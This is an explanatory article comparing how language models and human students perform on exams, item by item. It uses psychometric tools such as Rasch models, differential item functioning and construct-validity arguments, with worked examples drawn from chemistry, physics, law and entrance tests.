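GPT-4o earned 88% of the marks on ordinary multiple-choice questions in mathematics but 29% on worked solutions. Guessing explains little of this gap, because correcting for it lowers the 88% only to 83%. Worked problems are usually harder for students too, which suggests that in mathematics the model scored lower on harder material, at least between question types. However, a worked solution also gives a model more ways to lose marks.

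In history, written answers cost GPT-4o and Qwen2-72B few extra marks, so writing at length was not the problem in itself.

The quotation questions come closest to pure recall, yet GPT-4o earned only 2 of the 6 marks on one set of papers, and Qwen2-72B earned 2 on the other. WQX earned all 6 on both sets. Its training on exam material may have helped, but six marks per paper are too few to tell.

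Lei and colleagues partly blame inconsistent marking for the scatter. They counted how often a mark was more than one standard deviation from the average for that model and subject. The share was as high as 41% in politics and often below 20% in physics. But about 32% of values in any normal distribution are that far from the average, so a share near a third does not indicate unusual disagreement. The same teachers' marks for students' answers would be a better standard.

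### Reasoning length as a measure of difficulty

Lei and colleagues suggest measuring how difficult a question is for a model instead of for people. They measured each question's difficulty by the number of tokens that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 wrote before answering. With this measure, the R² of the Rasch model rose from −0.22 to 0.10.

This is an improvement, but the new curve removes only about a tenth of the squared error left by predicting the average. Reasoning length also depends on more than difficulty. A long calculation can be easy, and a model may keep writing because it has already made a mistake. In the Korean grammar study, too, s1-32B's response times were a poor guide to its errors. Reasoning length may help predict a model's errors, but it cannot show whether students would find the same questions hard.

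### Comparisons with students' results

To compare how hard questions are for students and for models, researchers need the share of people who answered each item correctly. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) uses this information for 1,053 multiple-choice items. Of these, 549 came from American school tests in reading, history and economics, and 504 from Cambridge reading tests for learners of English.

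The researchers tested 18 downloadable models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each question, they recorded the probability each model gave to the correct letter, averaged over four orderings of the options. They then correlated this probability with the share of people who answered correctly. Using probabilities avoids much of the noise in right-or-wrong marks.

The strongest correlations were on the Cambridge items for lower-intermediate learners, where they ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 across models. Squaring these figures shows that people's results accounted for about 10% to 31% of the variation in the models' probabilities. Most of the other correlations were weaker, and larger models did not clearly agree with people more than smaller ones did. On some history questions for nine- and ten-year-olds, certain models were more confident on the items that children found harder.

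Agreement was better in reading than in history or economics, possibly because a reading question supplies the passage, and a confusing text can make the question harder for both people and models. The difficulty of a history question depends more on what a child has been taught. A fact that few ten-year-olds know may appear thousands of times in a model's training data. If so, an item that tests recall could easily show differential item functioning (DIF), meaning it is easier for one group than for another of equal overall ability.

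These models answered with a single letter and had no room to reason, so the results may not apply to reasoning models. The results do show that weak agreement is not just a result of Lei and colleagues' ratings.

Earlier work on much simpler neural networks also found some agreement. *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns* (2019) used Rasch models to estimate item difficulty on two language tasks, separately from people's answers and from networks' answers. The human and network estimates correlated positively but imperfectly, and more closely for the more complex network. Estimates from two halves of the human answers correlated at about 0.99, so unreliable human data did not cause the differences between people and networks.

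Zhou and colleagues cite a study that found stronger agreement, in which the order of item difficulty was almost the same for GPT-3.5 as for students (rank correlation 0.87). Agreement evidently depends on the test and the model, so a single figure for all models would be misleading.

### Official difficulties from Brazil

Brazil's national exam, ENEM, offers another way to compare models with people, because the exam authority publishes the difficulty of each item, estimated from candidates' answers. ENEM uses an extended version of the Rasch model:

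*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*)/(1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here *a* measures how sharply an item separates stronger from weaker candidates, and *c* is the chance that a very weak candidate gets it right by guessing. With *a* = 1 and *c* = 0, the formula becomes the Rasch model. Under the extended formula, two candidates with the same number of correct answers can receive different ability scores. Someone who misses easy items but gets hard ones right will seem to have guessed some answers.

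Taschetto and Fileto, in *Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, scored ten models in this way. In mathematics, Meta's Llama 4 Scout got 12 of 44 items right and Llama 4 Maverick got 14. Yet Scout's estimated ability was 0.92, more than one standard deviation above Maverick's −0.52. The simplest explanation is that Scout's correct answers were mostly on items that human candidates found easy, while Maverick's were more scattered. If so, Scout's errors matched human difficulty more closely than Maverick's, even though Scout made more of them.

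A similar reversal appeared across the whole exam. DeepSeek R1 answered 75.4% of items correctly and DeepSeek V3 72.1%, but R1's ability score was lower (1.27 against 1.70). R1 may have missed easier items, or items that separate candidates especially well. Taschetto and Fileto used the official difficulties to score the models but did not correlate those difficulties with the models' errors, so this evidence is indirect.

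Locatelli and colleagues calculated the average probability that a model would choose the same answer as a given student on the 2022 exam. For GPT-4, this was about 38% for a student who got 40% of the answers right and about 76% for one who got 90% right. The students' accuracy explained about 90% of the variation in this probability.

Most of this agreement is automatic, because GPT-4 usually chose the correct option and so matched students who did the same. The calculation does not show whether the model's errors fell on the items that students found hard.

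Models and students both did worse in mathematics and natural sciences than in humanities, but Locatelli and colleagues doubted that the cause was the same. They suspected that question structure affected the models more, since many science and mathematics questions required several steps. The limit of one token per answer would also have lowered the models' scores on these questions.

### Predicting difficulty is a different task

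Some studies ask models how hard a question would be for students. Brant and colleagues had ten models rate 1,031 ENEM items on a scale from 1 to 10, then compared the ratings with the official difficulties. The best models ranked the items moderately well, but the models tended to underestimate the items' difficulty.

Such ratings are weak evidence about the models' own errors. A teacher can know that most of the class will get a problem wrong and still solve it, and a model may be able to do the same. A model could also recognise that a question is easy for students and then get it wrong.

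Zhou and colleagues instead asked models to imitate students, using 15 questions on subtracting fractions that 536 American middle-school students had answered. They asked Gemini 3.0 Flash, with reasoning on, to predict a typical student's answers. The order of difficulty based on its predictions matched the order for real students only weakly (a rank correlation of 0.24).

The researchers then gave the model a description of each imaginary student, listing which of five skills the student had mastered. One student might be able to simplify fractions, for example, but not borrow from a whole number. The correlation rose to 0.86 when the researchers chose the skills at random, and to 0.90 when they matched the mix of skills to that of the real students. The model could imitate students' difficulties when given a description of their skills, but it may not have had the same difficulties when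 answering for itself.

### The Gaokao in 2026

Models have improved greatly since GPT-4o earned 467 points. In June 2026, eight models took the new papers, and the best score was 708 out of 750, according to *广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评* (2026), an article in the Guangdong newspaper Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Spark X2, from the Chinese company iFlytek, both earned this score with the science subjects. It would place them among the top students whose results the province does not publish.

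The newspaper used each model's highest reasoning setting and accepted its first response. Two experienced teachers marked the written answers independently and blind. The newspaper assembled the exam papers from versions circulating online, so some questions may have differed from the originals. It also used a geography paper from another province. The 2024 and 2026 totals come from different questions and markers, but these differences are unlikely to explain a rise of 241 points.

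The models still lost marks on writing. On the Chinese essay, worth 60 marks, the eight models scored between 53 and 57. The best essay lost one mark for running to 1,228 characters and two for a weak ending and an ordinary theme. The lowest-scoring essay lost marks for stock examples, a lack of individual detail and shallow argument. Writing also accounted for most of the difference between the models' scores in English, where they did about equally well on reading.

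In mathematics, most models had similar accuracy on basic and medium questions and differed mainly on the final problems, which are the hardest for students. Some models skipped steps or lost track of a long argument. Models also differed on multi-step physics problems. This pattern would be expected if questions that are hard for students were also hard for models, but the newspaper does not compare models with students question by question.

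Some of the lost marks had little to do with difficulty. Spark X2 lost 2 of the 17 marks on a final mathematics problem because it used a symbol from university mathematics. Other models reached correct answers by methods outside the school syllabus and risked losing marks for their working. A student who used the same methods could lose marks too.

Wu Kang, a mathematics educator, told the newspaper that AI would earn full marks on an ordinary Gaokao mathematics paper in about a year. A week earlier, *从高考数学满分到AI辅助填志愿，国产大模型走到哪一步了？* (三北, 2026) had already reported that Tencent's assistant Yuanbao scored 150 out of 150 in mathematics. Yuanbao scored 142 out of 150 in Chinese, losing marks mainly on the essay.

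## Chemistry, physics and entrance tests: students and chatbots compared item by item

On one high-school chemistry test, chatbots averaged 76% and students 71%. On individual questions, however, the chatbots ranged from 44 points behind the students to 50 points ahead. Exam researchers look for such differences by analysing differential item functioning (DIF), which compares test-takers who did equally well on the rest of the test.

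### How DIF works

To test an item, researchers match members of two groups by their scores on all the other items, then compare how often the matched members got that item right. If a large difference remains, they flag the item.

In this invented example, 200 students and 60 chatbot answer sheets fall into two bands according to their scores on the other 19 questions.

| Score on the other questions | Students right | Students wrong | Chatbots right | Chatbots wrong |
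|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8–12 | 96 | 64 | 3 | 7 |
| 13–17 | 36 | 4 | 36 | 14 |
| Both bands | 132 | 68 | 39 | 21 |

Students did much better than chatbots within each band. In the lower band, 60% of students and 30% of chatbots got the item right, and in the upper band, 90% and 72% did. The item looks equally easy for both groups overall, with 66% of students and 65% of chatbots getting it right, only because most of the chatbots are in the upper band.

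The odds ratio measures the difference between students and chatbots within a band. In the lower band it is (96/64)/(3/7) = 3.5, so the students' odds of a right answer were 3.5 times the chatbots'. In the upper band it is (36/4)/(36/14), also 3.5. The Mantel–Haenszel method takes a weighted average of the bands' odds ratios, and a result of 1 would mean no DIF.

Another method, logistic regression, fits a curve instead of sorting people into bands:

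log-odds of a right answer = β₀ + β₁*R* + β₂*G* + β₃*RG*

*R* is the score on the other items, and *G* is 0 for a student and 1 for a chatbot. If β₂ differs from zero and β₃ does not, one group has the same log-odds advantage at every level of ability. If β₃ differs from zero, the advantage changes with ability and may reverse.

Comparing two groups' total scores does not reveal whether any item shows differential item functioning (DIF). *Checking Equity* (Martinková, Drabinová and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples. On a 20-item physiology test, men averaged 12.7 and women 11.9, but no item showed DIF. In a simulated test, men and women had identical distributions of total scores, but two items showed DIF.

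An item can show DIF and still be fair. On a Czech medical school's admission test, women did better than men on an item about childhood illnesses, and the faculty kept it because doctors need that knowledge. A DIF flag means that performance on an item depends on something besides overall ability, and subject experts then have to work out what.

### Students and six chatbots

In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to two tests. One was a 22-item chemistry test that 931 high-school students took while preparing for their final exam. The other was the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam, which more than 4,800 people took.

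The researchers used an older and a newer model from each of three companies: GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro from Google, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. They gave each chatbot the whole test as a PDF and asked for a list of final answers. They did this 20 times per chatbot, in separate sessions, and pooled the 120 answer sheets as if each came from a different test-taker.

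Regression flagged ten items on each test. Four of the ten favoured chatbots on the chemistry test, as did six of the ten on the entrance exam, and the rest favoured students.

Mantel–Haenszel flagged many more items than regression did, 17 in chemistry and 29 on the entrance exam. These included all 20 that regression flagged, but with the opposite direction every time. Noise is unlikely to reverse all 20 results, so it is more likely that the labels for one method are the wrong way round. In chemistry, the Mantel–Haenszel results give chatbots the advantage on exactly the eight items on which students scored higher, while the regression's directions fit the scores. Zeinfeld and colleagues treat the reversal as a disagreement between the methods and prefer regression because it gave fewer false alarms.

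To estimate the false-alarm rate, the researchers ran a negative control in which they replaced the chatbots with random groups of 60 students, repeating the analysis 50 times for each test. Students should not differ systematically from other students, so any flag is a false alarm. Regression produced no false alarms on the entrance exam, but in chemistry it flagged three items between 8 and 11 times each. Success on those items was almost unrelated to success on the rest of the test, with correlations of 0.04 to 0.11. The researchers therefore recommend using only items with a correlation of at least 0.20, which would remove one of the ten chemistry items flagged in the chatbot comparison.

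### What the flagged questions had in common

Two chemistry experts reviewed the flagged items and discussed these eight. The scores are percentages.

| Item | What the question requires | Students | Chatbots | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 | Knowing that table salt consists of ions, not atoms | 56.3 | 86.5 | −30.2 |
| 16 | Tracking concentration as a solution changes | 42.9 | 91.7 | −48.8 |
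| 17 | Applying conservation of matter to a whole experiment | 48.4 | 97.9 | −49.5 |
| 19 | Assigning oxidation states and following electrons | 37.4 | 80.2 | −42.8 |
| 6 | Interpreting representations of solutions | 91.8 | 47.9 | 43.9 |
| 7 | Interpreting representations of solutions | 96.8 | 66.7 | 30.1 |
| 14 | Calculating a mass from a gas volume | 82.7 | 45.8 | 36.9 |
| 15 | Using gas volumes measured "under the same conditions" | 78.3 | 36.5 | 41.8 |

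The experts concluded that chatbots did well on questions that followed formal rules and could mislead students through a common misconception. Students did better than chatbots on questions that depended on a diagram, subtle wording or a long calculation.

The results do not match a division into recall and rule application. Items 14, 15, 16 and 19 all require rules, but students led by about 40 points on the first two and chatbots led by more than 40 points on the last two. Item 14 requires converting a gas volume to moles, using the balanced equation to find the moles of another substance, and converting those to a mass. Item 16 also has several steps, so the number of steps doesn't distinguish the items where students led from those where chatbots led either.

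If a benchmark grouped items 14, 15, 16 and 19 as "applying rules", students would average 60% and chatbots 64%, even though their scores differ by at least 36 points on every item in the group.

The items that favoured chatbots were also ones that students found hard. Chatbots averaged 86% on the seven items that fewer than 60% of students got right, and 82% on the six that more than 90% of students got right. Chatbots can lead by a wide margin only on items that many students get wrong, so the experts may partly have been describing what makes chemistry hard for students.

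The chatbots may have struggled with the long calculations because the prompt asked only for final answers, as on the Swedish entrance exam. The newer chatbots may have reasoned before replying, but the published chemistry scores combine results from newer and older chatbots.

The experts knew which group each item favoured before they looked for a reason, and they did not compare the flagged items with unflagged ones, some of which may also contain diagrams or subtle wording. They also did not explain item 22, on which chatbots scored 24% and students 66%.

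Explaining DIF is hard even when both groups are human. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) used language models to analyse 42,180 English and mathematics items from American school tests. Many of the words associated with DIF reflected minor topics that the examiners had included on purpose. The paper suggests this may be why expert reviews of flagged items are often inconclusive.

### Six chatbots are not 120 people

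Twenty answer sheets from one chatbot contain much less information than answers from 20 students, because the same chatbot tends to repeat its answers. If each chatbot supplies *m* of the *n* answer sheets and ρ is the correlation between its answers to an item, the effective number of independent test-takers is about

*n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

With 20 sheets per chatbot and a correlation of 0.5 between sheets from the same chatbot, the 120 sheets are equivalent to about 11 independent ones. If each chatbot repeated its own answers every time, the 120 sheets would be equivalent to six.

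The negative control does not test for this problem, because it replaces the chatbots with 60 different students. Suppose 75% of students can solve an item. If researchers picked six at random and counted each one's answer 20 times, the group would score 50% or less about one time in six. If they then treated these as 120 independent answers, they would see overwhelming evidence of a difference. A negative control that repeated each student's answer in this way would show how many of the flags could arise from repetition.

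The six chatbots may not form a single group either, so an average over all of them may describe none of them well. In *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses* (Strugatski and Alexandron, 2025), the three older chatbots took the same chemistry test and a 20-item entrance test. The researchers counted how often each answer sheet had an easy item wrong and a harder one right, judging difficulty by the whole group's results. Chatbots had more of these reversals than students on both tests, but they differed from one another. GPT-4o was the most distinctive in chemistry, and Gemini was the most distinctive on the entrance test.

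Testing more models would help, and *LLMs as Math Examinees* (2026) describes a plan to give the international TIMSS mathematics test to 300 of them. However, different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. People would also agree more often than chance, since some wrong options are tempting. But more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, so testing more of the best models may add little independent evidence.

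Matching chatbots with students is also difficult when the chatbots score near the maximum. If a chatbot gets every other question right, researchers can match it only with the few students who did the same. Those students will probably get the remaining question right too, which leaves almost no room for a chatbot advantage to appear. In the chemistry and entrance tests, the newer chatbots formed a separate high-scoring cluster. Zeinfeld and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the matching less reliable, though they also checked the method on the older chatbots alone. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues note that researchers cannot reliably estimate the difficulty of an easy item when nearly all simulated students get it right.

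Even in the middle of the range, equal scores may not mean equal ability. Suppose a chatbot solves all ten text questions on a test and none of the ten diagram questions. DIF would match it with students who also scored 10 out of 20, perhaps with five right of each kind. The chatbot would then seem to have an advantage on text questions, even if the best students also solve all ten. Sühr and colleagues' objection about measurement invariance therefore also applies to DIF, especially if many items favour one group or the other.

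### A physics test and the word "comoving"

A change in wording can produce a large gap on a single item. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues, 2026) used a 21-item physics test about how motion looks from different points of view, such as from a bridge or a moving boat. The test was not public when the researchers gave it to the chatbots, so remembered questions cannot explain the results. The paper compares the chatbots' scores with those of 267 first-year physics students at the University of Trento in Italy.

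The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, a faster and cheaper model. Each received an image of one question at a time and had to describe the picture, work through the physics and choose an answer. The researchers ran every question 30 times per model, for a total of 1,890 responses. They switched off GPT-5.2's reasoning mode in the main experiment to control how much its answers varied, while the Gemini models used theirs.

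GPT-5.2 chose the wrong answer to the first question in 97% of runs, although 87% of the students had solved it. The English translation used "comoving" for the Italian *solidale al corpo*, which here means "attached to the body". In special relativity, "comoving" can refer more narrowly to a frame of reference that matches an accelerating object's velocity only for an instant, whereas an attached frame stays with the object. Tufino and colleagues concluded that GPT-5.2 had taken the word in a specialised sense.

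Replacing "comoving" with "attached" raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 3% to 80% and cut the gap between it and students from 84 points to 7, without changing the physics. Both Gemini models scored 100% with either word. GPT-5.2 may have had trouble with the original wording because it had learned a technical meaning of "comoving" that the question's writers did not intend.

The students presumably read the Italian version, which did not have this ambiguity. The cause would not have been visible in a category average. This one word changes GPT-5.2's overall score on the 21-item test by 3.7 points, and it would change the score in a seven-item category by 11 points.

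Translation can have similar effects on a larger scale. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports a DIF analysis with language models as the test-takers and English as the reference. On average, 48.3% of the items in MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, and 31.8% of the items in MMLU showed DIF in another language. Poor translations may explain some of these differences, but models may also be weaker on certain words or topics in some languages.

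### What the averages hide

After the correction, GPT-5.2 averaged 73.3% on the physics test, compared with 61.5% for the students. The next table shows the percentage of right answers on six of the 21 items. Students gave one answer each, while each model's score covers 30 runs.

| Question | Students | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2, reasoning off | GPT-5.2, high reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
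| Attached frame of reference | 87 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 93 |
| Drone seen from a boat | 84 | 93 | 40 | 0 | 13 |
| Liquid on a frictionless slope | 21 | 100 | 100 | 7 | 90 |
| Liquid on a slope with friction | 39 | 57 | 33 | 3 | 13 |
| Pendulum in free fall | 31 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Orbital motion | 81 | 100 | 100 | 43 | 93 |

In the drone question, a boat travels along a river while a drone flies straight across the river. Test-takers must say whether the drone's speed is greater, smaller or the same when seen from the boat instead of from a bridge. If the boat moves at 3 metres per second and the drone at 4, the drone's speed relative to the boat is √(3² + 4²) = 5 metres per second. When the paths are perpendicular, the drone's speed is greater seen from the boat, whatever the two speeds are.

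In all 30 runs, GPT-5.2 answered that it was impossible to tell without knowing the speeds. Its written descriptions of the picture wrongly showed the drone flying partly along the river, which would make the answer depend on the speeds. Its physics was therefore correct for the picture it described. A high level of reasoning raised its accuracy only to 13%.

On the pendulum and orbit questions, by contrast, GPT-5.2's errors were mainly in the physics, and nearly all of them disappeared with reasoning on. A category that combined these two questions with the drone question would show a moderate improvement from reasoning, although the improvement was large on these two and very small on the drone question.

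Of the two similar-looking questions about liquid on a slope, students did better on the one with friction and the Gemini models did better on the one without. Gemini 3 Pro led students by 79 points on the frictionless slope and trailed them by about 6 on the other, an average lead of 37 points.

The official answer can also create a gap. Tufino and colleagues accepted two answers to the orbit question, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 100%. In a separate check of the models' settings, they accepted only one, and the same responses scored 0%. This change lowered Gemini's average for the whole test from 88.6% to 83.8%.

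### Whether models make the same mistakes as students

Students and models with equal scores can still differ in their wrong answers. On the physics test, GPT-5.2 got 11 items wrong at least once. Its most common wrong option matched the students' on four of them, but it answered all four correctly in most runs. On the drone question, the students' most common wrong answer was that the speed stays the same, an option GPT-5.2 never chose.

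Each model also tended to repeat one wrong option, while students' errors were more spread out. Tufino and colleagues see this as evidence that the errors have different causes. However, they compared repeated answers from one model with single answers from 267 people. A student who answered the same question 30 times might also keep making the same mistake. It would be fairer to compare the spread of answers across many models with the spread across students.

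Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, found more similarity. They tested ten downloadable models on 3,202 four-option questions, each answered by at least 50 students, in subjects from mathematics to reading. When the models chose a wrong letter, they picked the students' most common wrong option 49% to 59% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%.

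A better standard is how often students who get the question wrong pick the most common wrong option. In an example from the paper, 30% of students choose one wrong option, 20% another and 15% the third, so 46% of the students who were wrong chose the most common one. If that example is typical, the models' errors were at least as concentrated on the popular wrong options as the students' errors were.

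When the researchers instead scored each option's text separately, without showing the model the alternatives, the match fell to 39–44%. Part of the resemblance may therefore come from comparing the options side by side, as students do. The physics test also relied heavily on drawings, and there is little reason to expect a model that misreads a drawing to choose the same wrong answer as a student who misunderstands the physics.

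Zeinfeld and colleagues' chemistry results are compatible with Liu and colleagues' study, although Zeinfeld and colleagues thought the two disagreed because chatbots avoided wrong options based on common misconceptions. The chemistry result is about how often chatbots were right, while Liu and colleagues looked only at models' wrong answers. A model can choose misconception-based options less often than students do and still choose the same wrong option as students when it makes a mistake.

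## What a gap between question types can show about ability

People led the average KoGEM model by 35 points on phonology and by 19 on norms. Anyone who concludes from this that models are worse than people at applying rules has to assume four things:

1. The questions in each group need the same process, such as applying a rule.
2. People and models both use that process to answer them.
3. People and models took the test under comparable conditions.
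4. The process causes the gap, and differences in difficulty or prior exposure do not.

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) describes an influential account of test validity that Messick proposed in 1989 and Kane later refined. On this account, validity depends on the evidence and assumptions that connect a score to a particular interpretation, so a score can support a modest conclusion without supporting a bolder one.

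### Three law questions that all need rules

A mock Thai bar exam shows how hard it is to tell whether a group of questions needs memorisation or reasoning. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, gave three essay questions to eight language models and to 42 law students and practitioners preparing for the real exam. Three examiners wrote new questions for the mock exam, so no model could have seen them before. The researchers copied the models' essays into the same kind of booklet that people used, and did not tell the examiners that models had written any of the answers. These are the average marks.

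| Question | Marks available | Models | People | People's lead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Debts of a partnership | 10 | 3.00 | 3.86 | 0.9 |
| Authority of company directors | 10 | 5.25 | 4.45 | −0.8 |
| Shareholders' resolution | 10 | 4.88 | 3.73 | −1.1 |
| **Total** | **30** | **13.12** | **12.04** | **−1.1** |

In the partnership question, three people run a grilled-chicken business. One orders 100,000 baht of chicken despite the objections of the other two, who refuse the delivery. One section of the Thai code forbids a partner from making a contract that another partner opposes, but that rule applies only among the partners. Another section makes all partners liable to outsiders for ordinary business, so the supplier can claim the money from any of the three. Models that discussed only one of these rules lost most of the marks.

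Akarajaradwong and colleagues describe the other two questions as rewarding "more mechanical doctrinal pattern-matching". If they are right, models did worse on the question where they had to decide which rule governed the case than on the two where the choice was more obvious. All three questions need rules, and the models did better than people on two of them, which counts against the simple claim that rule-based questions favour people.

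But the description may not fit the second question. A company has replaced its directors and registered the change, but the government has not yet published it. The former directors order 20 refrigerators in the company's name and keep them. Normally the company could argue that the former directors had no authority, but an exception protects a seller who acted in good faith, so the company must pay. A candidate must see that the exception overrides the general rule, which is much like choosing between the two sections on partnerships. The researchers call the questions more or less mechanical when explaining the scores, but report no separate rating of what each one required.

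There are also too few scores to draw a firm conclusion. On the partnership question, Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 9 marks and two other models earned none. With only eight models, the standard error of their average is about 1.1 marks, which is larger than the human test-takers' lead. Gemini and Grok 4.1 Fast scored higher on this question than their average on the other two questions, so the pattern does not hold for every model.

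A different examiner marked each question, so differences in marking could also have contributed to the gap. All three examiners also marked a sample of five answers per question. In the directors sample, three answers reached the right conclusions without citing the exception. The examiner who had marked everyone's partnership answers gave these three 1 or 2 marks, while the other two examiners gave them between 6 and 8. The examiners agreed much better on the partnership sample, so that examiner's strictness probably does not explain the low marks on the partnership question. But the models' lead on the directors question might have been different if the stricter examiner had marked all the answers to it.

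If the questions in a group need different processes, the gap is still a correct average for that set, but it can't be attributed to one process. In the high-school chemistry test, for example, four questions that all required rules had large gaps, some in each direction. Results for individual questions would show such differences, but *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that benchmarks often leave the ability they measure undefined and provide little evidence about individual questions.

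### Applying rules to new cases

People and models may also answer the same question in different ways. Suppose a restaurant bans dogs to stop noisy pets disturbing its customers. A quiet guide dog violates only the wording of the rule, and a squawking parrot only its purpose. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) used cases like these to test whether models judge rule-breaking as people do.

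In the first experiment, which ended in January 2025, 115 people and four models rated on a seven-point scale whether someone had broken a rule. Some received cases that were already online. Others received matching cases that the researchers wrote after the models' training data ended, so no model could have remembered people's answers to the new cases.

Both people and models took account of wording and purpose, on old and new cases. A violation of the wording raised people's ratings by about 3.1 points on the old cases and 2.8 on the new ones. The researchers had not expected this difference, and all four models also gave less weight to the wording on the new cases. The shift in people was very small, so the matching direction is only modest evidence of a shared understanding. The models' use of both wording and purpose on new cases is stronger evidence, because memory of published answers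 cannot explain it.

This makes it hard to argue that models can only recall and cannot apply rules. But the experiment measured agreement with people rather than accuracy, because there is no official answer to whether a guide dog breaks the restaurant's rule.

Nunes and colleagues also found that similar answers can have different causes. In earlier research, people relied more on a rule's purpose when they had to answer within four seconds, and more on its wording when they had to wait 15 seconds. The researchers described these conditions to models without imposing a real deadline or delay. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B did not change their judgements. Among four newer models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash shifted in the same direction as people, while GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 shifted in the opposite direction, giving more weight to purpose when told to wait.

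A shortage of time did not cause the shift in Haiku and Gemini. They may have reproduced the effect of time pressure because they learned from text how people in a hurry tend to judge.

In a further experiment, more reasoning effort made no detectable difference to the judgements of three of the five reasoning models tested. The researchers conclude that models can usually apply this kind of rule without long deliberation. In mathematics, however, written working greatly raised some models' scores. "Rule application" therefore covers both tasks that models do immediately and tasks that need many steps. This is another reason to doubt that the term describes a single process.

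### Shared errors in everyday reasoning

People do not always apply general rules to questions that seem to call for them. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, asked 142 people and 46 models to complete short stories by choosing between two options. In one story, the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. The soup is not on the stove, so the expected answer is that it gets colder, but people and models often chose "warmer".

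People got 71% of the questions right, where guessing would have scored 50%. Gemma-4-12b, a fairly small Google model, got 61% right, and its results across question types correlated closely with people's, at 0.89. Details that should not matter affected both. In a separate set of stories, 79% of people said that coffee on the table would get colder when someone turned on the stove, but fewer than 1% said the same about stew.

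Inattention does not explain the errors well. When the researchers repeated some questions with a second group of 70 people, those who got a question wrong the first time were much more likely to get it wrong again. But the researchers accept that the stories are somewhat ambiguous. Nearly everyone who read about the stew may have assumed that the cook was about to heat it, which would make the "wrong" answer reasonable.

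Someone who applied the rule that a stove heats only what is on it would give the same answer for coffee and stew. Most people answered the two differently, so a question that seems to test a general rule may not do so, even for people.

Studdiford and Lupyan then switched off some of the models' attention heads, the components that pass information between words. Some heads responded mainly to the objects in a story, such as a painting or a mountain, and others mainly to abstract relations, such as "north of". Switching off the object heads made the models' answers much less like people's, while switching off the relation heads had less effect. The researchers infer that the models resemble people because the models match patterns, and that people probably do the same.

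The inference about people is weaker, because the researchers could intervene only in the models. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes mechanisms that are sufficient for a task from those that are necessary. If a model reaches human-like answers by matching patterns, pattern matching is sufficient for those answers, but people could still reach them another way.

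The best models were also less like people. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% of the questions right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, partly because they avoided mistakes that people often made. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2026) calls a system human-level if it matches people's accuracy and human-like if it also has similar errors and uncertainty. A gap in exam scores is evidence about whether a model is human-level, because it shows whether people or models answer more of these questions correctly, even if they use different processes.

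Even that comparison can be hard to interpret when people disagree with the official answers. Ying and colleagues asked 117 people to answer questions from nine AI benchmarks on subjects such as humour and morality. On average, people agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time, but when they judged whether a remark was supportive, they agreed only 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing. Most exam questions are less subjective, but a question about language norms could have a similar problem if the official standard differs from what most people say or write. A low human score would then partly reflect the difference between the standard and ordinary usage.

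### What comparable conditions would mean

Many of the comparisons between people and models were not made on equal terms. In KoGEM, the people who answered the phonology questions were mostly not the ones who answered the norms questions, and on the Swedish exam the models had to answer in one token. Reports of human performance can also lack basic details. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) cites a study that tested only one person but claimed that a program classified images better than humans.

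*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), recommends giving people and AI systems the same instructions, worked examples, response format and tools. This is a sensible starting point, but identical conditions can still favour one side. For instance, limiting each multiple-choice answer to one token restricts an ordinary language model much more than a person, who can think before writing the letter.

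The Thai exam had a different imbalance. People wrote by hand for up to three hours without electronic aids, and the models had no search engine or other tools. But the Thai code is public and may well have been in the models' training data, and models do not get tired. Cowley and colleagues advise researchers to consider human memory and fatigue when designing a comparison, unless those limits are what they want to study.

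Researchers can therefore reasonably compare a model with people either under the same restrictions or with each working in the way that suits it best. Reporting both comparisons would show how much of a gap depends on the restrictions. If researchers have results from only one set of conditions, they can still conclude that the model they tested, with the settings they used, scored higher or lower than the group of people they tested. That may be all a business needs to know if it plans to use the model with those settings.

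### How difficulty and exposure can create a gap

A larger gap on one question type can arise without a weakness in a particular skill. In this invented example, Rasch ability is 2 for people and 1 for a model on every question. The pronunciation questions differ from the others only in being harder.

| | Spelling, difficulty −1 (%) | Pronunciation, difficulty 1.5 (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| People | 95.3 | 62.2 |
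| Model | 88.1 | 37.8 |
| Gap (points) | 7.2 | 24.5 |

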